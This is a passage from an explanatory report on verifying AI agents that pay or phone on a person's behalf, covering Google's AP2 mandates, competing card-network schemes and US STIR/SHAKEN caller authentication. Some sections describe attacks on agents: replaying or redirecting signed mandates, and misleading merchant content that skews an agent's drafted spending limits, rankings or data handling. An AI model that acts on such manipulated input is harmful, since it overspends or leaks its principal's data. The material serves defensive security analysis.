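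```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "max": 12000, "currency": "USD" },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Router Shop", "Cable Corner"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "e93a" }
  ],
  "cnf": "ana-agent-key-7",
  "exp": 1800529200
}
```

The maximum is in cents. AP2's page defines the field as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so a developer who copied the example could set a limit a hundred times too low. The "reference" entry is the fingerprint of Ana's open checkout mandate, which lists the two shops and the two router models. The "cnf" field identifies the agent's key, so another agent can't use the payment mandate. The mandate expires at 11:00 UTC on 21 January 2027, because AP2 recommends the shortest period that leaves enough time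 for the task.

The purchase then goes as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The trusted surface shows Ana the limits. She approves them, and it signs both open mandates.
2. Ana goes to bed.
3. The agent finds a router for $109 at Router Shop, which signs the cart.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates containing the cart's fingerprint and signs them with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares them and returns a payment token.
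6. It sends this token and both checkout mandates to Router Shop, which makes its own checks.
7. Router Shop's payment processor checks that the token is for this cart and takes the payment.
8. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

The agent's signature in step 4 has authority only because Ana's open mandates name the agent's key and the cart is within her limits.

### Which carts pass

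Suppose the agent brings back one of these carts:

| Cart | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A listed router | $109 | Passes |
| A listed router at $115, plus $9 delivery | $124 | The credential provider refuses |
| A listed router at $109, plus a $6 cable | $115 | The merchant refuses |
| A router that isn't on the list | $89 | The merchant refuses |

The second cart fails because the limit applies to the full payment, and delivery takes it over $120. The third costs less than $120 but includes a cable that isn't covered by Ana's list. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the items in the cart must match her list exactly. The credential provider checks only the payment, so it would issue a token for that cart, but the merchant would then refuse the order before anyone charged her card.

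The division of work is:

| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The signatures on the checkout mandates, that the fingerprint matches the cart it signed, and that the shop and items are allowed |
| Credential provider | The signatures on the payment mandates, and that the amount, payee and any other payment limits are met |
| Payment network, if it takes part | The same as the credential provider |
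| Merchant's payment processor | That the payment token is for this cart |

The bank that issued Ana's card isn't in this table unless it is also her credential provider. Under AP2's documentation, others can share the payment mandate with the bank, and payment messages can carry a signal that an agent was involved. The bank can also challenge the payment and ask Ana to confirm it in her banking app. But AP2 doesn't define what the bank must check, so the bank may see little more than it would in any other card payment.

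A merchant or credential provider must refuse a mandate that contains a limit its software doesn't recognize. This is safe, but it restricts which limits a buyer can set. One of the documentation's examples is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2's own cart limits cover only which merchants and items are allowed. A developer could add a limit for distance from the stage, but it would work only with ticket sellers that supported it. Otherwise the agent would have to list acceptable seats by product code. When a merchant can't confirm that a cart meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the cart personally.

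#### Keeping the limit private

Ana might not want Router Shop to know that she would pay $120. Her limit is in the payment mandate, which under AP2 is meant for the payment companies. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, however, the merchant receives the payment mandate as the token in the payment details. If the token isn't encrypted, the shop could read the limit. It couldn't charge more for that order, because it would already have signed a cart for $109, but it might use the figure the next time Ana's agent visits.

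### Whose signature is it?

The phrase "Ana signs" covers two quite different arrangements in AP2's *Agent Authorization*.

In the first, an issuer such as Ana's bank puts a credential on her phone, and the phone signs each mandate after she approves it. She can use this credential with many different agents, and the merchant has to trust only the issuer. The credential doesn't have to include her name. AP2's example reveals the last four digits of the card, the card network and an ID for the credential.

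In the second, the company that provides the agent shows Ana the approval screen and signs with its own key. She doesn't need a credential, but each merchant has to decide whether to trust each agent company. The merchant also has only the company's word that Ana agreed, the same weakness as when a login provider signs a delegation token for her. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key where the agent can't access it, so that the agent can't approve its own mandates.

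Neither arrangement covers an agent that hires another agent. The current specification leaves delegation between shopping agents for later.

### Using a mandate twice

A signature remains valid however many times someone presents it. Suppose Ana's agent sends its closed mandates, the connection drops, and the agent tries again. If the payment system checks only the signature and the expiry date, it could charge her $218 for two routers. Someone who copied the mandates from a system log could cause the same double charge deliberately.

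Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied this problem in AP2. Their paper, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, was published in February 2026, before version 0.2 of the protocol. They distinguished replaying a mandate in the same transaction, as in the case of Ana's second router, from using it in a different one, for example by redirecting it to another merchant. They argued that the protocol at that time did not require anyone to make sure that a mandate worked only once or that it reached the intended merchant.

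Their fix is a checkpoint that every request must pass before it reaches the merchant or payment company. It adds two checks:

- **Context:** the mandate contains a fingerprint of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The checkpoint computes this fingerprint again from the actual request and rejects the request if the two differ.
- **Single use:** the mandate contains a one-time number, called a nonce. The checkpoint records the number on first use and rejects it after that. Checking and recording happen as one step, as when agents reserve money from a shared budget.

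Lan and colleagues tested this with simulated agents and a mock merchant. They also switched off each check in turn:

| Checks in use | Same transaction again | Different transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| Plus single use | Stopped | Missed |
| Plus context | Missed | Stopped |
| Plus both | Stopped | Stopped |

A mandate protected only by a single-use limit can still be redirected if the attacker uses it first, and checking only the context does not stop repetition because the second request is identical to the first.

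The full version stopped all the attacks. The basic version stopped none, as expected, because it had no check that could have caught them. The result confirms that the two added checks do different jobs. It doesn't show how often real payment systems would have let these attacks through, since those systems may have their own protection against duplicate charges.

Verification took little time and memory. At 10,000 transactions a second, it took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent checking the signature, which any version would have to do. The list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes, but continuous use would probably require more, because the test lasted 10 seconds and the proposed design keeps each number for 60. At the same rate, a full minute's worth would need about 72 megabytes, which a server can easily hold.

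#### What version 0.2 changed

Version 0.2 of AP2 added defenses against replay. In its sample documents, each closed mandate from an agent includes a one-time number and, like an access token, names its intended recipient.

Open mandates are harder to protect. Ana's mandate lets her agent buy a router from either of two shops, so a faulty agent could order one from each. AP2 forbids the agent to try the second shop unless the first has sent a signed rejection, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ana's credential provider is better placed to prevent the second purchase, because both payments go through it. AP2 already expects verifiers to track the number of purchases and the total spent when a mandate allows repeat purchases.

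### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Lan and colleagues note that their checkpoint can't help if someone manipulates the agent before it obtains the mandate. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on this problem in *Beyond the Mandate*, a later study of AP2 version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five system configurations. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and covered all eight high-risk threats in five demonstrations.

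In one example, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from a merchant affects the limits that the agent drafts, and a weakened safeguard fails to block them. The user approves a mandate to pay any seller up to $80, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid and every later check passes, because the price is within the limit that the user signed.

If a model drafts the rules for Ana, she could overlook a limit of $180 as easily as any other mistake. Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code, outside the model, compare the draft with what the user asked for. They also recommend that the trusted surface display the exact limit and point out when a mandate allows any seller.

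Replay just misses their high-risk group. Their risk score averages two numbers out of 10, one for ordinary security severity and one for how far the attack involves features typical of agents, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high:

- Misleading the agent before signing: (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2
- Replay with a single agent: (8.9 + 4.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.3

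Replay attacks have the higher ordinary severity but score lower overall because they don't depend much on how a language model behaves. A merchant deciding what to fix first could still reasonably put them near the top.

Aviv and colleagues also summarize earlier research. Debi and colleagues found that malicious content could change an AP2-style agent's product rankings and make it leak user data, even though the mandates were signed. Hu and Rong compared several payment protocols and found none that fully secured both the buyer's authorization and accountability for the final payment.

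### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI and Stripe

Other companies have their own schemes, which give the merchant different evidence:

| Scheme | Who is the agent? | Who is the person? | What did the person agree to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A key, and sometimes the company behind the agent | Only what the credential reveals | Yes, in the mandates |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has verified | No portable proof | No portable proof |
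| Mastercard's Agent Pay | An agent registered with Mastercard | No portable proof | Yes, if the merchant also gets a Verifiable Intent record |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The AI service connected to the checkout | The details given for the order | Indirectly, through a payment token |

The entries for Visa and Mastercard draw on *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), written for Nordic merchants. Visa's protocol and agent directory help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard lets only registered agents pay. Birch welcomes both but objects that registration with a card network is not portable, legally recognized proof of who the agent acts for or what that person authorized.

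Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which is compatible with AP2, is meant to fill part of this gap. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, Mastercard developed it with Google as a tamper-proof record of what a user told an agent to do and when. A record of Ana's instructions would answer the third question in the table, though a merchant might still need other evidence that Ana gave them.

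OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after AP2. It connects an AI service directly to a merchant's checkout and uses a token from Stripe for payment, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of payment protocols. The merchant appears to rely on the AI service and Stripe to establish that the buyer agreed. Relying on them is simpler than checking a chain of mandates, but it leaves the merchant with less evidence if the buyer later denies placing the order.

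With any of these schemes, a shop that delivers a router learns a name and address, but they don't prove that the person at that address sent the agent.

### Who maintains the standards

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the login-standards body that is also working on agent credentials. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent purchases, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Its payments group will evaluate and develop both further, according to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2.

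Competitors are working together on this. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, while CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents authenticate. Visa and Mastercard still run their own agent schemes. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that they are also working with the payments company Ant International to make their protocols compatible.

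EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for agent purchases by card and asked for comments. PYMNTS reported in October 2026 that the framework would let the companies involved in a payment find out what the customer had authorized. Card payments currently lack that information, so the framework could give Ana's bank some of the evidence that AP2 doesn't guarantee.

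### What is in live use

The card networks are ahead of AP2 in live use. In July 2026, Visa announced live purchases by agents in Europe with more than 30 banks and merchants, including lastminute.com and Frasers. Mastercard reports that all the banks issuing its cards in Europe can now support Agent Pay, and that it and Danske Bank have completed Denmark's first payment made entirely by an agent. Birch relays these announcements, which show that the systems work but not how many customers use them. A bank that supports Agent Pay may have handled very few payments by agents.

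People are letting agents shop for them. Shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse, and purchases averaged more than $200, according to company figures that Birch cites. The figures don't show what evidence of permission the shops received.

In September 2026, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's purchase and how anyone could confirm it. Merchants probably can't wait for a single answer. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no one protocol will win, so a shop may have to accept a registered agent from one customer and a signed mandate from the next.

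## How telephone networks authenticate callers

An agent that phones Ana's broadband provider can't hand over an access token or a mandate, because an ordinary call delivers only sound and the caller's number. Phone companies in the United States now sign many of those numbers. A valid signature is much more useful to the broadband provider if Ana's agent calls from her own phone than if it calls from a rented line.

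### Why caller ID could be falsified

The number on a caller ID display is text that the calling side sends when it sets up the call. When a few large companies ran the telephone network, the company that owned the line filled in the number, and the others had little reason to doubt it. With internet calling, a business can connect its own software to a carrier and fill in the number itself. For years, the networks carrying the call passed on whatever the business entered.

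Displaying a number other than that of the line being used, known as spoofing, is sometimes legitimate. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), mentions businesses that display their main number when they call from a line used only for outgoing calls. So a carrier can't reject every spoofed call. It has to find out whether the caller has a right to the displayed number.

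Ana might want her agent to show her mobile number even when it calls from a server, so that the broadband provider's system finds her account, but a thief would want to show her number for the same reason.

### Signing a call, step by step

US telephone networks authenticate callers with STIR/SHAKEN. STIR is a set of signing methods from the IETF, and SHAKEN is the telephone industry's specification for using them. The largest US carriers had to adopt STIR/SHAKEN by mid-2021.

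Suppose Ana's agent calls the broadband provider at 10:20 on 20 January, using her mobile phone and her own number:

1. Ana's carrier, the originating provider, looks at what it knows about the caller and the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
2. Its software writes a short record called a PASSporT, which contains both phone numbers, the time and the level.
3. It signs the PASSporT with the carrier's private key and attaches it to the SIP INVITE, the message that asks the next network to set up an internet call. The PASSporT includes the address of the carrier's certificate.
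4. Any carriers in between pass the PASSporT along.
5. The carrier that serves the broadband provider's phone lines, called the terminating provider, fetches the certificate and checks that an approved authority issued it.
6. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, and compares the numbers and time in the PASSporT with those of the actual call.
7. It decides whether to connect the call, label it or block it.

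A simplified PASSporT for this call might look like this:

```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "passport",
  "ppt": "shaken",
  "x5u": "(address of the carrier's certificate)"
}
{
  "attest": "A",
  "orig": { "tn": "12025550117" },
  "dest": { "tn": ["12025550143"] },
  "iat": 1800440400,
  "origid": "8f2c-51d7"
}
(signature)
```

The first block describes the signature, and "x5u" is the address where the terminating carrier can find the certificate. In the second block, "orig" is Ana's number, "dest" is the number she is calling, and "iat" is the time of signing. "origid" is a code that only the originating carrier can interpret, which can later use it to find where the call entered its network.

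The destination number and timestamp limit how a copied PASSporT can be reused. Someone who copied this one couldn't use it to call Ana's bank, because the bank's number isn't in it. They could try it on another call to the broadband provider, but the standard recommends that carriers reject a PASSporT more than about a minute old.

Carriers sign the call information in a PASSporT but don't encrypt it, so every network that handles the call can read it. The signature lets the terminating carrier detect whether someone has changed the information. The FCC describes the originating carrier as "encrypting" the information and the terminating carrier as decrypting it, which is a common mistake.

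The signature also comes from the carrier, not from Ana or her agent, and the carrier signs before anyone speaks. The PASSporT is therefore the same even if the agent then speaks in a clone of Ana's voice or invents a competitor's price.

### Who may sign

A signature is worth little if anyone can get a certificate, so the industry controls who receives one. Three kinds of organization are involved:

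| Organization | What it does |
|---|---|
| Governance Authority | Sets the rules for getting and losing certificates, and chooses the Policy Administrator |
| Policy Administrator (currently iconectiv) | Gives approved carriers a token that entitles them to certificates, and approves the Certification Authorities |
| Certification Authorities (11 as of April 2026) | Issue certificates to carriers that hold a token |

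The certificates expire, and a carrier has to show its token again to get a new one, so it can't renew if the Governance Authority has revoked the token. The FCC says no carrier has yet appealed a revocation to it. The FCC has also asked whether the Governance Authority should be able to suspend a token immediately when the evidence against a carrier is serious enough, and investigate afterwards.

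A carrier may pay another company to sign its calls, but it must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate. A wrong level can then be traced to the carrier rather than the contractor.

Most of the problems with STIR/SHAKEN arise because the certificate identifies the carrier that signed the call but doesn't show whether that carrier checked its customers carefully.

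### Levels A, B and C

The attestation level is the carrier's own statement of how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to the number. The definitions come from ATIS, a telephone industry standards group, and use three conditions:

- The carrier is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network.
- It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer.
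- It has established a verified association between the customer and the number.

| Level | When a carrier may use it |
|---|---|
| A, "full" | It meets all three conditions |
| B, "partial" | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the customer's association with the number |
| C, "gateway" | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when it brings in a call from abroad |

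The ATIS standard also allows level C when a carrier can't meet the conditions for A or B. But the Governance Authority's guidance treats a C from the originating carrier as improper, on the view that a carrier should at least know who its own customer is. The FCC has asked for comments on whether to make that restriction a rule.

Level B or C means that the carrier doesn't know enough to rule out a false number, so honest callers can get these levels too. For example, video relay services let Deaf people make phone calls through an interpreter. One such service, Convo, told the FCC that its users' calls might get level C, and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. Companies whose agents phone on a customer's behalf could have similar problems.

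### What level A leaves out

Level A is about a number and the carrier's direct customer. The PASSporT doesn't include the customer's name, although the carrier may well know it. Nor does it give the purpose of the call, whether a machine is speaking, or for whom. (Separate rules deal with artificial voices and disclosure.)

The word "customer" matters a great deal for agents, because the carrier's customer may not be the agent's principal. If carriers applied the definitions correctly, Ana's agent would probably get these levels:

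| How the agent calls | The carrier's customer | Level | What the broadband provider can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ana's phone, showing her number | Ana | A | The call came from Ana's line |
| From a temporary number that a calling service got from its carrier | The calling service | A | The number belongs to some customer of that carrier |
| From the calling service's lines, showing Ana's number | The calling service | B | Very little about Ana |
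| Through a foreign carrier | Unknown to the US gateway | C | Very little about anyone |

Google's Call for Me fits the first row, and Grok Bot fits the second. Both calls could properly receive level A, but only the first has any connection with Ana that the broadband provider can look up.

A scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can also get level A, because the carrier has identified its customer and assigned the number. The caller ID is genuine even though the call is a scam.

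Level A helps a third party answer one of the six questions, which person the caller is acting for, provided the number is that person's own. Even then it is weak evidence, since a thief or a flatmate may be using Ana's phone. It doesn't show whether Ana gave the agent this power, whether $58 is within her limit, or whether she withdrew permission ten days ago.

### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

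A carrier called Lingo Telecom put these spoofed calls on the network. The FCC found that Lingo had given 3,978 of them level A attestation. Lingo's customer had certified that it had a verified association with the numbers it used, and Lingo accepted the certification without checking the number on these calls.

Lingo was an authorized carrier and signed with its own certificate, so a terminating carrier that checked the signature would have found it valid. But Lingo had taken a false claim about the number from its customer and passed it on as though it had verified it.

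In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million civil penalty, half of what the FCC had first proposed and about $250 for each call wrongly given level A. It also agreed to do more thorough checks on its customers and the carriers that send it calls. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025.

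Lingo's attestation would have been just as wrong if a human impressionist had recorded the message, although the case is often told as a story about deepfakes. The correct attestation level would have stopped Lingo from vouching for the number, but it would not have exposed the imitation.

### What carriers don't know about their customers

Lingo was careless, but even a careful carrier can lack the information it needs to assign level A. The FCC describes two common cases, which it calls "knowledge gaps."

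A problem arises when a customer gets its phone numbers from one company and makes calls through another. Suppose Agent Maker, which runs Ana's agent, rents 500 numbers from NumberCo and sends its calls through CallCo, which is cheaper. CallCo has to sign the calls. It knows Agent Maker, but the record of which numbers Agent Maker has is at NumberCo, and CallCo has no such record. Under the ordinary rules, CallCo should therefore use level B.

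Resellers create the other gap. If Agent Maker buys its phone service from a reseller, and the reseller buys from CallCo, CallCo's direct customer is the reseller, and CallCo may never have heard of Agent Maker. There can be several resellers in a row, and each one puts the signing carrier a step further from the caller.

A single call can have both problems. Calls from agents seem especially likely to have them, because the company that makes an agent often isn't a phone company and, as with Claude, relies on an outside calling service. A carrier in such an arrangement might know the calling service, or only a company that the service buys from, and has no particular reason to know who asked for the call.

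The standard gives carriers wide discretion over what counts as a right to use a number. ATIS writes that this is ultimately "up to service provider policy", and adds that a carrier's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is. The FCC thinks some carriers have interpreted the standard too loosely.

#### Carelessness or bad faith?

In its proposal, the FCC calls unclear rules the primary cause of wrong attestation levels, then in the next paragraph calls the presence of bad carriers the main driver. The difference matters because clearer rules will help a confused carrier but not a dishonest one.

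ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyzes robocalls, told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls it examined, and 25 carriers for 80%. The FCC's database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, so those 45 were fewer than one in 200. If confusion about a standard were the cause, the problem calls would probably be spread across more carriers. Carriers also earn money from the calls they accept, as the caller-identity company Numeracle pointed out, which gives them a reason not to examine those calls closely.

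Large and presumably well-meaning carriers make mistakes too. Transaction Network Services, which sells call-analysis products, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. It found that certain top-tier carriers had given level A to around 8% of their calls from such numbers, while other carriers had given it to 57%.

These percentages cover only calls from invalid numbers, but they are some of the clearest evidence available. An invalid number can't properly be associated with any customer, so every one of those A-level attestations was wrong, whether or not the call itself was fraudulent.

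ZipDX told the FCC that some carriers choose an attestation level that is too low because they want to attract less scrutiny, while others choose one that is too high because they want their calls to look trustworthy.

### Delegate certificates

NumberCo could solve CallCo's problem by vouching for Agent Maker's numbers in a form that CallCo can check. That is the purpose of a delegate certificate, which ATIS describes in a separate standard that US carriers don't have to follow. It works roughly like this:

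1. NumberCo assigns the 500 numbers to Agent Maker and issues it a certificate that covers those numbers and no others.
2. Agent Maker places a call from one of them. It signs the call information with its own private key and sends it to CallCo with the certificate.
3. CallCo checks Agent Maker's signature, that the certificate leads back to NumberCo, and that it covers the number on this call.
4. CallCo already knows Agent Maker as a customer. It now also has evidence of the right to the number, so it can choose level A and sign the call with its own certificate.

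This is the telephone system's closest equivalent to delegation. NumberCo gives Agent Maker a limited power, which Agent Maker uses under its own name and key. CallCo can verify the limit without taking Agent Maker's word for it. The new certificate can't cover more than the one above it, as in the chains of credentials that agents pass to one another.

The chain delegates only the right to use a number. The certificate cannot record Ana's $60 ceiling or her ban on cancelling. It also comes from the company that controls the number, not from Ana, who has the authority to change her contract.

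The ATIS standard for delegate certificates is meant for internet calling companies and business customers, not individuals. Ana's mobile carrier therefore may not be able to issue one for her number so that her agent can call from Agent Maker's lines and still get level A. The rules are unsettled even for businesses. The FCC proposes to accept delegate certificates from companies that supply phone service to others, and asks about the risks of letting ordinary businesses use them too.

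It also asks whether carriers should have to accept these certificates. It declined to require this in 2024 because it had too little information about the costs and benefits. One possible benefit is accountability, because a delegate certificate can be traced to the company that assigned the number. Regulators could then ask that company, for example, why it gave 500 numbers to a fraudster.

The FCC also mentions VESPER, a standard still in development in spring 2026. It extends delegate certificates by having someone vet a person or company before confirming their right to a number.

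### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells robocall-prevention software, publishes the most regular public figures on signed calls. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls that hundreds of its carrier customers received from other carriers. In August, 54.8% of those calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus has recorded.

In April the share had been 42.3%, and all but half a percentage point of the increase came before August. A rise of 12 points in so few months could mean that carriers have started signing many more calls, but it could also come from a change in who buys TransNexus's software or in the traffic those customers receive. The company gives no reason in its August report. The figures cover its customers' incoming calls, not a random sample of American ones, so they don't establish a national trend.

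A call can also lose its signature in transit, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks and the PASSporT can't cross an older one. The FCC suspects that some carriers route calls through older networks on purpose. It proposes to bar carriers from accepting unsigned internet calls. It also proposes to close a gap in the current rules, which require only the first intermediate carrier to sign a call that arrives unsigned.

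Close to half of calls are unsigned, so the broadband provider, like a website, can't yet treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud.

#### Robocalls at each level

TransNexus also reports how many calls at each level it identified as robocalls. The last column below multiplies its two figures together:

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 1,000 calls received |
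|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 5.4 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 2.2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.2 |

The three levels add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%. TransNexus doesn't explain the 7.3-point gap, so the last column leaves out any robocalls among the calls in that gap.

A call with level A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with level C, so the levels can help a carrier decide which calls to examine more closely. But level A calls are so much more common that they still made up about 39% of the robocalls in the table, and a carrier that let every level A call through unexamined would miss all of those.

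Some robocalls are legal, such as a dentist's automated reminders. Figures the FCC collected on illegal calls are less encouraging. Numeracle told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had level A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies, and found that more than half had level A or B.

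The bankers' figure doesn't separate spoofed calls rated A from those rated B, and only the A ratings were certainly wrong. A carrier that assigns a B is stating that it knows its customer but has not verified the number, and both can be true of a spoofed call.

The carriers with the most robocalls give level A to most of the calls they sign. In August, the ten signing carriers with the highest percentage of robocalls gave level A to 71% of their signed calls and level C to 27%, according to TransNexus. The FCC cites an earlier TransNexus figure of 89.4% for level A, among the ten carriers considered the most prolific sources of robocalls. The lower figure may be a sign of improvement, but the ten carriers may not be the same, and one carrier leaving the list could change the figure considerably.

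### Verified caller names

Even when level A is correct, the broadband provider gets only a number, not a name. Caller names on American phones have mostly come from databases that the recipient's carrier searches by number, and the entries can be old or wrong.

Rich Call Data puts the name in the signed information instead. It extends the PASSporT with fields for a name, a logo and a reason for the call. For a call from Agent Maker's own number, the extra fields might be:

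```
"rcd": { "nam": "Agent Maker" },
"crn": "Calling about a customer's contract"
```

If someone altered the caller's name in transit, the signature would no longer match. But somebody has to check the name before signing it, and the stated reason for the call is just what the caller chose to write.

To use Branded Calling ID, a scheme run by the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, a business has to submit a complete list of the numbers it wants to use, for comparison with outside databases, and warrant that it has the right to use them. CTIA's scheme requires more than Lingo did of its customer, because the business has to name the numbers and someone looks them up.

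Level A does not show which company is calling, but a verified name would. On Ana's call, the broadband provider's representative would see "Agent Maker" and could decide whether to deal with it, but would still have to find out which customer the agent was calling for. If the agent called from Ana's own phone, the verified name would presumably be Ana's, and the representative might be more inclined to think that Ana was on the line.

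In October 2025 the FCC proposed a rule for terminating carriers that choose to show on a customer's handset that a call received level A. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), these carriers would also have to deliver verified information about who the caller is. Without that information, a tick beside an unfamiliar number could lead people to trust a caller whose name they don't know.

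Under this proposal, a carrier could avoid the duty by not showing level A. Transaction Network Services argued in its comments that the FCC should fix level A before using it as the trigger for anything else. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, doubted that dishonest carriers would check names properly and warned that some would knowingly accept false ones. A spoofed call that showed both level A and a bank's name would be more convincing than today's spoofed calls, so it matters whether the FCC fixes level A before or after it ties other requirements to it.

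### What the FCC has proposed

The proposal on names is one of several. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FCC had turned any of these into final rules:

| Date | Subject | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Caller names | Carriers that show level A would also have to deliver a verified caller identity |
| March 2026 | Phone numbers | Certification and disclosure duties would extend to every provider that gets numbers, directly or through another company |
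| April 2026 | Customer checks | Originating carriers might have to identify new and renewing customers, verify the information, keep it and check it again later |
| May 2026 | Attestation | Fixed rules would govern levels A, B and C, and carriers would have to investigate the carriers that send them calls |

The May proposal deals most directly with the failures described above. It would write the three levels into the FCC's own rules and make a carrier meet its customer-checking duties before it could use A or B. It would also specify what counts as a verified association between a customer and a number:

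- **Accepted:** the carrier assigned the number to the customer itself, or a company that supplies phone service to others presents a delegate certificate.
- **Not accepted:** the customer makes a general promise to use only its own numbers, as Lingo's customer did, or the number is on a list of those that should never make calls.
- **Undecided:** the customer signs an agreement that lists its specific numbers, or a central database records who holds each number.

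For resellers, the FCC proposes that the company that serves the caller directly should decide the level. This would put the decision with the company most likely to know the caller. Resellers without their own network equipment currently don't have to take part in STIR/SHAKEN, so many small companies would have to learn the rules for the first time. Fraudsters presumably prefer some of these companies.

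The proposal would also ban carriers from deliberately choosing a wrong level or selling a better one. The FCC is worried about arrangements that require a customer to buy another product to get level A. It asks for evidence of how common they are, which suggests it has little.

Carriers would have to collect information about each carrier that sends them calls, including its owners, finances, real business address and any recent investigations. The FCC expects this to raise the cost of setting up a new company after regulators shut down the old one. It acknowledges that collecting and sharing so much sensitive data also creates risks. These duties would begin at least a year after publication of the final rules, so they could not take effect before late 2027.

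In July the FCC opened another proposal, on the Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers must register before others may accept their calls. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) connected the proposal with a new federal working group on payment fraud and scams.

### The vote of 19 November 2026

The FCC has moved faster to regulate who can obtain phone numbers. Internet calling companies can apply to get numbers directly instead of renting them from another carrier. In December 2025 the FCC extended its newer certification requirements to companies that had received this right before August 2024, as *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access* explains. These companies must certify, among other things, that they won't knowingly use their numbers to assist illegal robocalls, spoofing or fraud. The FCC (2025) said it extended the requirements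 because bad actors were using the growing number of such companies to get around caller ID authentication.

On 19 November 2026, the FCC adopted rules under which internet calling companies need new national security certifications before they can get numbers directly. The rules apply to existing holders as well as new applicants, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The decision also restricts companies using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and the FCC is considering whether to revoke existing rights to numbers, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026).

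These rules may keep some numbers away from people who would misuse them, but they don't change how carriers choose an attestation level, and they don't make the caller's name appear on the recipient's phone. A company that meets every new requirement can still rent numbers to an agent service without knowing who the service's customers are. The March proposal comes closer to addressing that problem, because the FCC (2026) wants more visibility into what companies do with the numbers they receive, including those they get from someone else.

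### Britain and France

Ofcom, the UK's telephone regulator, consulted on a signing system similar to STIR/SHAKEN and decided in February 2024 not to go ahead for the time being. It has instead concentrated on where calls come from. British carriers are supposed to block most calls that arrive from abroad but show a UK landline number, since a genuine landline call would normally start inside the country. This method needs no certificates or attestation levels, but it does not stop calls that start in Britain from showing a false number.

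France enforces call signatures more strictly than the United States does. A 2020 law made carriers responsible for authenticating French numbers, and since October 2024 they have had to cut off calls that fail the check, with exceptions such as French mobile phones used abroad. American carriers still connect many unsigned calls.

An honest agent could have trouble under either approach. If Ana lived in Britain and her agent called the broadband provider from a server abroad, showing her landline number with her consent, a carrier might block the call. Her consent would make no difference, because the carrier would check only the number and the route.

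## What someone who answers an agent's call can check

Suppose Ana's agent calls her broadband provider from her phone, and the call arrives with a correct level A signature. Her number and account appear on the representative's screen. The provider now knows which line the call came from. To learn anything else, the representative has to ask questions or contact Ana some other way.

The table compares how Ana's agent would do on six common checks with how a thief's agent would do if it had the same details about her:

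| Check | What it tests | Ana's agent | A thief's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Which line is calling | Passes from her phone | Passes if a carrier wrongly vouches for the number |
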